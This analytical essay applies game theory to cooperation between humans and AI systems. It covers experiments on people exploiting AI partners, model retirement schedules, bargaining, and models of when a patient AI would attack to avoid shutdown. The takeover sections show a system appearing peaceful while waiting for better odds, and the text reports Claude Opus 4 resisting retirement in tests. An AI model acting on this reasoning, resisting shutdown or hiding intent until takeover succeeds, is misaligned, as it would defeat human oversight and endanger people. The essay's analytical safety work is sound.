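In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments with people recruited online. In most of them, a point was worth two cents. One was a Trust game in which the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 for itself with none for the first. At that stage the second player had complete power over the result, and there was no later round in which the first could retaliate.

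Of the people in this position, 75 percent chose the equal split when the first player was human, but only 34 percent did so when it was an AI agent. They had not expected the AI to behave worse. Before choosing, 83 percent had predicted that the AI would cooperate, and 79 percent had predicted this of a human. The pattern was similar in the other games where defection paid:

| Game | Participants | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
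|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 403 in both roles | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 201 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 204 | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 205 | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 326 in both roles | 43% | 22% |

The small difference in the Stag Hunt could be due to chance. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the cooperator but less than they would have earned by cooperating. If people simply wanted to beat machines, they would have defected there too. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people trusted the AI and took advantage of it. In the Reciprocity game, where the partner had first taken a risk to be kind, people who exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

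Another 636 people took part in repeats of the Trust and Chicken games. The Trust result held, but in Chicken more people cooperated with the AI than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute the increase partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the repeated Trust game, people still exploited an AI agent that they had been told was earning money for an institution. This suggests that the agent having no use for money is not the full explanation. People might be more reluctant if a particular person stood to lose, so in *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) use an artificial agent that plays on behalf of a human. In a study that Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, people still showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that a language model was deciding for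 the other person. They behaved normally when they were unsure whether it was.

What people believe about their partner can affect how they cooperate, even when the partner's behaviour does not change. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds each against what they believed were a human, a rule-based program and a language model. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, but what people believed it to be changed most of the measures of cooperation.

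A machine seems to avoid exploitation better by being fair than by being more generous. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 participants played with selfish, cooperative or fair AI agents. Only the fair agents won as much cooperation as people give each other, even though they sometimes broke promises made before the game.

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but it reached the level seen with supposed humans only when players could do both. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 percent of people cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether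 the partner was a human or an AI.

### Machines that play for their own payoff

A machine that has learned when cooperation is worthwhile is less likely to be exploited. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested such a machine in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,847 people. In each round, a player received 120 points for defecting against a cooperator (T), 90 for mutual cooperation (R), 40 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating against a defector (S). 1,000 points were worth one pound.

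Grim trigger is an equilibrium at these payoffs if the chance of another round, which serves as δ, is at least 0.375. But a player that cooperates first also risks being the only one to do so. Suppose it thinks its opponent is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect. Grim trigger is then the better choice only if

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

This gives 1 − 50/120, or about 0.583. Blonski and colleagues tested one value of δ above this threshold and two below it. People faced another human, an algorithm that imitated human play, or an algorithm that had learned by trial and error to maximise its own payoff. They knew which type they were facing. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round, after some practice:

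| Chance of another round | Against a human | Against an imitator | Against a payoff-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator behaved like the human players, so the gap of 11 to 23 points between the first two columns is probably a reaction to playing a machine. The payoff-maximiser always opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85 and never at 0.40 or 0.55. Blonski and colleagues stress that it followed the theoretical threshold exactly, though nobody had taught it the theory. But there were only three values of δ, so any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well.

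At 0.40, the payoff-maximising machine averaged 47 points and its human opponents 37, less than the 40 they could have secured by always defecting. The machine's advantage here came from skill rather than greater strength. At 0.85, people averaged 87 points and the machine only 56, because many people took advantage of its willingness to cooperate.

If each side is equally unsure about the other, the stricter threshold mainly affects the weaker side in the unequal game at p = 0.6. The weaker side's threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.50, while the stronger side's rises only from 0.92 to 0.94. The weaker side's rises more because it has little to gain from raiding and a lot to lose from being raided while it keeps the peace. Fear of the opponent can therefore make a weaker side aggressive even when temptation would not.

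### Talking to an AI partner

Conversation is one of the most effective ways to reduce that fear between people. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether it also works when one player is a machine. In the laboratory, 126 people each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with T, R, P and S of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80 percent chance of another round. Some chatted with the model only before the first round of each game, and others before every round. Anwar and Georgalos compared them with 108 people who had played one another in an earlier experiment.

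| Average cooperation | First three games | Last three games |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, chat before the first round | 79% | 83% |
| With a human, chat before the first round | 60% | 94% |
| With the AI, chat before every round | 83% | 82% |
| With a human, chat before every round | 74% | 99% |

People cooperated readily with the AI from the start but, unlike human pairs, did not become more cooperative with experience. In the last three games with chat before every round, an estimated 71 percent of people in human pairs cooperated unconditionally, compared with 12 percent of those playing the AI. With chat only before the first round, about half of those playing the AI used grim trigger, while about half of those in human pairs used the more forgiving tit-for-tat. People also made more explicit promises to the AI than to human partners and, when they chatted only before the first round,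 sent it fewer friendly or emotional messages.

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people cooperate with AI without trusting it the way they trust each other. The difference could also have a simpler explanation, because in human pairs both partners gained experience from one game to the next, while the AI started each game with no memory of earlier ones, so only the human could learn. The human and AI results also come from separate experiments, and the chats with the AI were longer.

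Conditional strategies penalise defection, so cooperation that rests on them isn't necessarily worse for a side that might one day be weaker. They work only if the AI takes future rounds into account. Anwar and Georgalos cite a study by Akata and others (2025) in which the older model GPT-4 was unforgiving after a single defection but did not respond to changes in the chance of another round. The payoff-maximising algorithm in the experiment by Blonski and colleagues responded fully to that chance.

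## How long life and patience change the strategy

A threat to withhold future cooperation works only on a player that expects to have a future and cares about it. AI systems might be called immortal because software doesn't age, but that doesn't necessarily make them very patient. "Immortal" can mean that a player has no fixed last period, that it is very likely to survive each period, or that it cares about payoffs in the distant future.

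A player can have good odds of surviving each round, no known last round, or patience without having the others. A soldier at the front has no fixed last day but a poor chance of surviving each day. A tenant with an unbreakable five-year lease is sure to stay until the last month but knows exactly when that is. An AI system that could run for a thousand years may care only about finishing today's task.

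### Survival multiplied by patience

Let β be the value today of one unit that a player is certain to receive next period. Let h be the *shutdown probability*, the chance per period that humans permanently switch off or replace an AI system that has stayed cooperative. The system gets next period's payoff only if it is still running, so its discount factor is

δ = β(1 − h).

For a person, the chance of dying takes the place of h. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) used this equivalence in the laboratory. They couldn't make some volunteers more patient than others, so they gave the volunteers different chances of staying in the game.

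Some invented yearly figures show how the two parts combine:

| Player | β | Chance of ending each year | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.97 | 2% | 0.95 |
| Patient AI system, rarely shut down | 0.999 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Patient AI system, replaced after two years on average | 0.999 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Impatient AI system, never shut down | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |

In the 100-unit example at p = 0.6, the stronger side kept an equal peace only if its δ was at least 0.917. Even a perfectly patient AI system would meet that condition only if h was about 8 percent or less. But h is a risk per round of dealings, and rounds can be much shorter than a year. If a system lasts 13 months on average and deals with people once a month, its h is about 7.7 percent, which is just low enough.

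A fixed end is a separate problem. If one system is certain to run for exactly 20 rounds and another has a 5 percent chance of shutdown in each round, both last 20 rounds on average. The second system has a δ of up to 0.95 and can cooperate throughout. Cooperation with the first unravels if both sides know when it will end, as in any game with a known last round, even though that system is certain to survive until then.

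### How long AI models last

An AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Developers can copy them and store them indefinitely, but stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and in the schedule that OpenAI publishes for its own models imply fairly short careers:

| Model | Release | Retirement date | Months in service |
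|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

A model can leave a consumer product even sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, though developers could still use it.

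Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and OpenAI normally gives at least six months for its main models. Customers need the notice, but it also replaces an uncertain end date with a known one. If a model learned that date and cared only about its own future dealings, those dealings would no longer give it a reason to cooperate.

An AI model's retirement need not be permanent. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model about its preferences before retiring it, but doesn't promise to act on them. Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, in the document that describes the character it wants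 Claude to have. There it also says that it intends to look for a way to preserve the weights if the company closes, and describes retirement as "potentially a pause". OpenAI's schedule contains no comparable promise about weights.

Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available after retiring it, to paying users and, on request, to developers. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing this for every model, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

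Storing a system's weights lengthens its horizon substantially only if the system is already patient. Suppose a developer has a 50 percent chance of retiring a system each year, and a retired system has a 50 percent chance of running again after ten years. If the system's β is 0.99, the chance of revival raises its effective δ from about 0.50 to 0.72. If its β is 0.8, the increase is only from 0.40 to 0.42.

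The promise also doesn't depend on how the model behaved. It can make a model less inclined to resist retirement, but a model that defects doesn't forfeit it. Revival would reward cooperation only if it were more likely for systems that cooperated.

All this supposes that the system wants to keep running. It may instead value survival only as a way of pursuing its goals. In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other option. A system that values survival only for the sake of its goals loses little if its successor shares them, and its horizon is as long as those goals require. If the successor has different goals, replacement ends the system's influence, even if someone keeps its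 weights. A system that expects this within months has a short horizon and little reason to wait.

The tests were artificial, and a model may be repeating stories about threatened machines rather than calculating. The behaviour may also be becoming less common. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay against current retirement practices, Fiora Starlight (2026) reports that newer models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones. She treats the change as a possible sign of psychological damage. Whatever its cause, the change would be good news strategically if the models' behaviour matches their stated attitudes.

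### Reputation when one player outlives the others

Suppose one player does last, and it meets a series of opponents who each play once but know what it did before. In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved that if the opponents see even a small chance that the long-lived player is committed to a particular move, a patient enough player can count on earning nearly as much as if it really were committed.

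In Chicken with Rapoport's payoffs, a driver does better to swerve if the chance that the other will drive on is above one quarter. Suppose newcomers at first see a 1 percent chance that the long-lived driver never swerves. A newcomer drives on only if they think the chance of a crash is one quarter or less, so each crash at least quadruples newcomers' estimate of the chance that the long-lived driver never swerves. After three crashes, that estimate is at least 64 percent, and every later newcomer swerves.

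The long-lived driver loses 5 in each of three crashes and then gains 2 in every meeting. At a δ of 0.99, this sequence is worth as much as a steady 1.8 per meeting. At 0.95 it is worth about 1, the same as if both drivers always swerved. Building a reputation for ruthlessness is therefore worthwhile only for a very patient player. The player doesn't have to be stronger than its opponents, but the opponents have to know its record.

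In other games, a patient player does better by becoming known as reliable. In Karpus and colleagues' Trust game, a second player that takes 100 points instead of an equal split of 70 each gains 30 once. If nobody trusts it again, it gets only 30 in every later round, a loss of 40 each time, so a long-lived player does at least as well by splitting equally if its δ is at least 0.43. Long life favours whichever reputation makes other players respond the way the long-lived player wants, whether that reputation is for good or bad conduct.

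Reputation can't bring peace in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents who play only once. They gain by defecting even against a player they trust completely, and they leave before that player can retaliate. A long-lived player gains from a peaceful reputation only if its opponents' best reply to cooperation is to cooperate.

With today's models, the developer is the long-lived player. Later models can learn from their training data how the developer treated earlier ones, so keeping small promises to retired models may make it easier to make larger promises to their successors. Anthropic hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts". A public record of kept promises is one way to do that, although a model would have reason to doubt the record if the developer also chose what went into the training data.

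### How mortal people act as a long-lived player

Human institutions can also act as long-lived players, because they outlive their members. In a simple example, everyone in an office serves one year as a junior and one as a senior, and always knows when they will leave. A junior can spend 1 unit of effort to give the senior a benefit worth 3, but seniors can't help anyone.

A junior still has reason to help if the next junior will help only a senior who followed the rule. The junior gives up 1 now and gains 3 a year later, so helping is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least one third. Cooperation continues even though everyone has a known last period, because there is always a junior who would lose next year's help by breaking the rule.

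In 1992, Michihiro Kandori extended this idea to repeated games in general. He showed that a version of the folk theorem holds for overlapping generations of players if they are patient enough, live long enough, and overlap with their successors for long enough.

States and firms also outlast the people who run them. A government can punish a treaty breach long after the treaty's signers have died, and a company still has to pay debts that its former managers ran up. The relevant comparison for an AI system's horizon is therefore often an institution's lifespan, not a person's. This makes the AI system's advantage smaller than human biology suggests, and a model in service for 14 months has no advantage over a state. But institutions act through people. A leader who faces an election next year may give up long-term security for an immediate gain, and successors can enforce an agreement only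 if they know what happened and are willing to accept the burden of enforcing it.

Models also overlap, since developers run old and new ones side by side. A series of short-lived systems with similar goals could in principle maintain an arrangement with humans or against them. Anthropic instructs Claude not to collude in unsafe behaviour with other AI systems or copies of itself.

### Patience in bargaining

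Patience also affects who gets the better terms. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a prize. The side that receives a proposal can accept it or make a counteroffer one round later. The only penalty for refusing is delay.

Let the AI system's discount factor be δ₁ and the humans' δ₂. When it is the AI system's turn, it asks for a share x. When it is the humans' turn, they ask for y. Each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

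1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Solving these gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If δ₁ is 0.99 for the AI system and δ₂ is 0.95 for humans, an AI system that proposes first gets 0.05/0.0595, or 84 percent. It would still get 83 percent if humans proposed first. Each round of delay reduces the prize's value by 5 percent for humans but only 1 percent for the AI system, so the AI system gets roughly five times as much as humans do. Both sides know this in advance, so they agree immediately.

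The advantage disappears if the AI system expects to be replaced soon. With a δ of 0.5, it would get less than 10 percent even if it proposed first.

Strength determines the range of deals both sides would accept, and patience affects only where in that range they settle. In the 100-unit example, suppose the AI system has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, and either side can break off the talks and fight. Humans expect 24 units from war, so they will refuse 16, and the AI system can get no more than 76. If humans have the 70 percent chance instead, they expect 56 from war, and the AI system can get no more than 44, however patient it is.

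In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) counts patience among the sources of an AI system's bargaining power, and assumes that this power grows with capability. Speed and the ability to make commitments might well grow with capability, but it is less clear that patience does, because a system's time horizon depends partly on how long people let it run. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were more capable than Opus 3, but Anthropic retired them after little more than half as long in service.

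### Why long agreements are hard to reach

Real negotiators often don't agree at once. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long horizon makes an agreement easier to keep but harder to reach. States that care about the future are less likely to cheat, because they have more to lose. They also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer.

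In a simple example of the problem, again with invented numbers, two sides can choose between two treaties. One gives the first side 6 units a year and the second side 4, and the other does the reverse. They get nothing until they agree. Once a year, each side in turn decides whether to accept its worse treaty or hold out.

In the equilibrium where both randomise in the same way, a side gives way with probability k on its turn, and k has to leave the other side indifferent between accepting and holding out. Accepting brings 4 a year from now on. Holding out brings 6 a year from next year if the other side then gives way. If it doesn't, another year passes and the first side faces the same choice again. The two options are equally good when

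4 = 6δk + 4δ²(1 − k).

At δ = 0.9, k is about 35 percent, so the two sides reach an agreement after about three turns on average. At δ = 0.99, k is about 4 percent and agreement takes about 25 turns. The more patient pair could rely on a treaty for much longer, but would also take much longer to agree on which one to sign.

Permanent terms between humans and long-lived AI systems could be especially hard to settle for this reason. Agreements that expire would lower the stakes of each negotiation, but the two sides would have to negotiate again each time one ended, and a known end date could give either side a reason to defect just before it.

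### Paying the impatient side first

Players who differ in patience can both gain by trading payoffs across time, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. The impatient player takes more at the start, and the patient one takes more later. Fujishige and Chen (2013) found that the possible gains generally grow as the horizon lengthens.

Suppose humans and an AI system divide 100 units a year, with δ = 0.95 for humans and 0.99 for the AI system. Instead of splitting the units equally every year, they could agree that humans get 70 a year for the first 14 years and 30 a year after that, with the AI system getting the rest. This is worth as much as a constant 50.5 a year to humans and a constant 65 to the AI system. Both do better than the 50 a year they would get from an equal split, even though the yearly total is the same.

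People seem to find such trades fairly easily. Agranov and colleagues had 204 people play repeated games in which one player got 6 points and the other got 1 if they coordinated, and both got nothing if they didn't. They could chat before each game. Pairs with equal discount factors mostly took turns getting the 6 points. When one player had a 30 percent chance of continuing after each round and the other had a 90 percent chance, the impatient player got the 6 points for the first two or three rounds in nearly every game, and the patient player got them after that. With a switch after two rounds, the impatient player can expect 7.9 points and the patient one 50.5. Taking turns, with the impatient player going first, would give them only 6.9 and 33.7.

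In that game, the plan was easy to keep because a player who departed from it got nothing that round instead of 1. In a conflict, the side that has already had its good years may do better by fighting. If humans and the AI system are equally strong, humans expect 40 units a year from war, so they would break the plan when their share fell to 30, however patient they were. Lehrer and Pauzner proved that this problem is general, since some trades that would leave both sides better off than their minimum cannot last at any level of patience. The plan is easier to enforce when humans are weaker. If the AI system has a 70 percent chance of winning, humans expect only 24 from war and would accept the 30.

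An AI system that pays first also has to trust humans not to switch it off in year 14, after they have collected their part of the bargain and just before its own begins. Humans face a danger afterwards, when the AI system's income rises from 30 units a year to 70. If it can turn income into strength, it may soon be able to demand part of the remaining 30. Humans could protect themselves by investing some of the early payments in their own defences, but an impatient side is least likely to do so.

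## When one successful attack ends the game

In a repeated game, a patient side keeps the peace because it would lose peaceful income in many later rounds if it raided now. Patience has the opposite effect when the attack is a *takeover*, which permanently ends the other side's power to respond if it succeeds. The attacker bears the losses from fighting once but collects the gains in every later round, so the more it cares about the future, the more the attack is worth to it.

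Even equal sides can face this incentive. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) describes two sides that contest a prize in every period and must keep paying for arms during peace. If they fight, the loser drops out for good, and the winner takes every later prize without needing arms.

In the tested version, the prize is 100 points, each side pays 30 for arms, and a war destroys 30 points of the first prize. Peace gives each side 20 points a period. War gives each side an average of only 5 in the first period, but 50 in each later one. A side that fights therefore gives up 15 points now to gain an average of 30 in every later period, which is worthwhile if δ is above one third. So peace needs δ to be below one third, whereas under grim trigger it needed δ to be above a threshold.

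In the experiment, 72 students chose between "split" and "flip", with no mention of war. They chose once per game, and a single "flip" was enough to start the conflict.

| Chance of another period | Average points from peace | Average points from war | Chose war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Students chose war much more often once it earned more than peace, but the small rise between the last two rows could be due to chance. At 0.75, they still chose peace about a third of the time, although war earned nearly twice as much on average. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk, since the loser of a war lost 30 points and got nothing afterwards.

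This result depends on the cost of arms, since equal sides would have no reason to fight if they could keep the peace without spending on arms. Skaperdas and Syropoulos had already found, in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), that conflict can waste more when the two sides value the future more. A stronger side can have a reason to fight even if arms cost nothing. In the 100-unit example at p = 0.7, a war that eliminated the loser would bring the stronger side 70 units on average in every later round, compared with 50 under a peace that split the units equally.

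### Saklakov's model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI system that humans might switch off. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) The system gets a payoff of r in each period it runs. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability h per period. It can instead take over, at a one-time loss of C. It then gets no payoff in the period of the attack but gets r in every later period, because nobody can shut it down.

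Because the risk of shutdown applies only while the system cooperates, δ here measures patience alone, and h appears separately. The two choices are worth

- r/(1 − δ(1 − h)) for staying cooperative, and
- δr/(1 − δ) − C for taking over.

With δ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25r and takeover 99r − C, so the system attacks if C is below 48.75r, almost 49 periods of income. A less patient system with δ = 0.9 attacks only if C is below 3.74r, even with ten times the risk of shutdown (h = 0.1). At δ = 0.5 and h = 0.5, the system wouldn't attack even if C were zero, because it would lose a period's income and discount the periods it gained too heavily to make up for the loss.

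If C is zero, the system attacks when δ is above 1/(1 + √h). This threshold is about 0.91 when h, the risk of shutdown, is 1 percent, and 0.99 when it is 0.01 percent. As δ approaches 1, the value of takeover grows without limit, while the value of cooperation never exceeds r/h. A patient enough system will therefore accept any fixed loss to remove even a tiny risk of shutdown.

Saklakov also makes a broader claim, that almost any system whose goals give no weight to human welfare will gain by taking over. He bases it on a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that in many decision problems most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. But a system can prefer to keep running and still be worse off attacking, as it is in four of the six cases Saklakov tabulates. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more cautious. He finds some truth in the claim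 that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of little use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

### Whether peace can be an equilibrium

Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the system and shutting it down first. He concludes that peace can be a stable equilibrium only if the system would lose on balance by attacking. Otherwise, humans will expect an attack and try to prevent it.

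The first half of this claim is right when the system strictly gains from an attack. When it exactly breaks even, mutual cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one. Saklakov's result that aligned systems never attack follows directly from his assumption that they would always lose more by attacking than they could gain.

A more important limitation is that Saklakov holds h fixed, although it depends on what humans decide. He recognises that an expected shutdown would strengthen the motive to attack, but leaves this out of his result. Suppose that δ = 0.99 and a takeover costs 40r, so that attacking is worth 59r. If h is 0.5 percent, cooperation is worth 66.9r and the system cooperates. If people become nervous and raise h to 1 percent, cooperation is worth only 50.25r and the system attacks. As in an assurance game, the expectation of peace and the expectation of conflict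 can each be self-fulfilling. Humans can therefore sometimes make peace possible by changing their own policy, even if they can't change the system's goals.

### When the takeover might fail

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The following extension, which isn't part of his model, gives it a probability w of success. If it fails, humans destroy the system. If it succeeds, the system earns r′ per period instead of r, because it may control more resources than before. Attacking is then worth

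wδr′/(1 − δ) − C.

The table gives the value of each choice in multiples of r, for an attack that uses no resources and has a 50% chance of success.

| w = 0.5, C = 0 | Cooperate, δ = 0.99 | Attack, δ = 0.99 | Cooperate, δ = 0.999 | Attack, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1%, r′ = r | 50.25 | 49.5 | 91 | 499.5 |
| h = 0, r′ = r | 100 | 49.5 | 1,000 | 499.5 |
| h = 0, r′ = 3r | 100 | 148.5 | 1,000 | 1,498.5 |

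In the first row, greater patience turns a narrow preference for peace into a strong preference for attack. The system expects humans to shut it down eventually, so cooperation offers it about 100 periods of income at most, while a successful takeover offers income forever. A patient enough system will therefore attack at any fixed chance of success. At δ = 0.9999, a system with a 1 percent risk of shutdown each period would attack even with a 99 percent chance of failing.

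Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI system unsure of victory is less dangerous than one that is sure of it, both because it is less likely to win and because it has less motive to fight rather than cooperate. The first row shows that the second reason can fail when cooperation leads to near-certain shutdown.

The result also depends on the assumption that takeover ends every danger to the system. A system that had defeated humanity could still break down, run out of spare parts or lose to a rival. If it still faced a 0.5 percent chance of destruction in each period, a successful takeover would give it only about twice as many periods, on average, as cooperation under a 1 percent risk of shutdown. It would then need at least an even chance of success to gain from attacking, however patient it was.

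When h is zero, the one-off cost C matters less as δ rises, because the system can spread it over a longer future. The risk of failure doesn't shrink in the same way, because a failed attack loses the system that whole future. A very patient system therefore attacks only if w is greater than r/r′. It never attacks if takeover wouldn't raise its income, and if takeover would triple its income, it attacks when its chance of success is above one third.

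A credible promise of continued existence is therefore worth most to a patient opponent. Reducing h from 1 percent to zero raises the value of cooperation by less than one period's income at δ = 0.9, but by about 909 periods' income at δ = 0.999. The promise needn't be perfect, but a more patient system needs a more reliable one. With w = 0.5 and r′ = r, peace requires h to be at most about 0.1 percent at δ = 0.999 and about 0.01 percent at δ = 0.9999.

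A promise never to shut the system down isn't enough if a takeover would greatly increase its income. If a takeover would multiply that income by 100, a chance of success just above 1 percent would justify the risk to the system, even if humans were certain never to shut it down. To deter an attack, humans would also have to give the system a larger income in peace, or the system would have to value each additional unit of income less than the one before.

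### Waiting to attack

In Saklakov's model, the system either attacks at once or never does. If attacking is worthwhile, delay only gives humans more time to shut the system down. If it isn't worthwhile now, it won't be in the next period either. This holds because the cost and the chance of success never change. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if the system were becoming more capable.

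Suppose its chance of success starts at 50 percent and rises by 5 percentage points each period until it reaches 95 percent. With δ = 0.99, h = 0.01, r′ = r and no cost of attacking, its main options at the start are worth:

- 49.5r for attacking at once,
- 50.25r for never attacking, and
- 86.8r for cooperating for nine periods and then attacking.

The third option is by far the best for the system, even with a 9 percent chance that humans shut it down before it can attack. A test that compared only the first two options would classify the system as peaceful. People would also learn little from its good behaviour during those nine periods, because a system that never meant to attack would behave the same way.

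Each period of waiting reduces the expected value of a later takeover by about 2 percent, half from discounting and half from the risk of shutdown. The system waits as long as its chance of success grows fast enough to make up for this loss, after allowing for the income it earns in the meantime.

People who foresee the attack are like the declining side in a preventive war, and the more they value the future, the more reason they have to act early. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested this with 72 participants. In each pair, one player's chance of winning a fight dropped from 70 to 30 percent after the first period, and the loser of a fight got nothing from then on. In theory, this player should accept a good enough first offer in a short game, where the chance of another period is 30 percent, but fight whatever the offer in a long game, where it is 70 percent. Once participants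 had some experience, they rejected 51 percent of first offers in the short game and 63 percent in the long one, a fairly weak effect in the predicted direction. Many fights in the short game probably happened because offers were too low, averaging 63 percent of the resource when the theory called for 73 percent.

A partial crackdown on the AI system can make matters worse. If people raise h from 1 percent to 8 percent at the start, the system attacks after three periods, when its chance of success is 65 percent. If they raise h above about 10 percent, it attacks at once. A sudden, complete shutdown would leave it no time to respond, but people would lose everything the system produced for them, and they may be wrong about its intentions.

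Another response is to stop the system from growing stronger, as Goldstein proposes. In the example, this would have to happen almost immediately, because at h = 0.01 the system prefers attack to permanent cooperation once its chance of success passes 51 percent. If the threat of shutdown were removed (h = 0), cooperation would be worth 100r and even a certain takeover only 99r, so growing stronger would give the system no reason to attack unless takeover also raised its income.

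A model has little reason to wait if it expects to be replaced soon by a successor with different goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* therefore looks at misaligned systems that are unlikely to take over or to create a successor that would take over on their behalf. Such a system may have no good alternative to a deal with humans.

### Attitude to risk

All these calculations assume that the system is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it values a 50% chance of 200 units as much as a guaranteed 100. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse instead, so that they value each additional unit of resources less than the one before.

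The amount needed to secure peace varies enormously. A risk-neutral system with an even chance of taking over the universe would stay peaceful only if it were offered more than half of it. Giving it that much would be ruinous and might enable it to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer anyway.

Forethought's main example is a system that assigns wealth of x dollars a value of

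1 − e^(−x/100).

This value rises quickly, then levels off. It is 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $394, and it never exceeds 1, even for the whole universe. An even chance of takeover is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than 0.5, which is enough to prevent an attack. As a steady wage, this is about ten cents a day.

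The required payment falls quickly as trust grows. By the same formula, it is about $179 if the system puts the chance of payment at 60 percent and $81 at 90 percent. But if the system thinks payment is less likely than a successful takeover, no sum is enough. A risk-averse system prefers whichever option it considers safer, which could be an attack.

The amounts also depend on how risk-averse the system is. If its aversion is 10,000 times weaker, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought still considers affordable for very capable systems. But a system that is too risk-averse might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51 percent chance of $394 for honest work.

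This kind of risk aversion also blocks the argument that a patient system will attempt takeover no matter how small its chance of success. The prize is never worth more than 1, however long the system expects to enjoy it, because Forethought applies diminishing returns to total wealth, including the present value of future payments. A system might instead have diminishing returns within each period and add up the periods. It would care less about a large r′ but would still gain without limit from living longer, so a patient one could still attack to avoid shutdown.

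Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain a system that is almost certain to win. It hopes to make deals with earlier systems, which may suspect that an apparent chance to take over is only a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals or to help make later systems safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse systems would never make the clumsy early attempts that might warn people, and would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that a system that revealed its misalignment in exchange for payment would provide just as good a warning without doing any damage. This answers the objection only if such systems accept the offer, and a system that expects its chances to improve may prefer to stay quiet and wait.

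Developers would also have to instil the right attitude to risk. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) explains that affordable training has to use low-stakes gambles, while safety depends on how a system chooses when the stakes are astronomical. The study tests whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, also avoids risk at much higher stakes after being trained to avoid it in low-stakes choices. Tests at the highest stakes have to use hypothetical gambles, and a model could turn those down but still act differently given a real opportunity to take over.

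## Trade and legal rights as a way out for humans and AI systems

An offer of payment restrains an AI system only if the system expects humans to pay. Between people, courts usually enforce payment, so a seller can deliver goods to a stranger and expect to be paid. An AI system has no such protection, because it is legally the property of the company that built it. It can't own money or sue anyone, and the company may keep whatever it earns, break any promise to it, or delete it.

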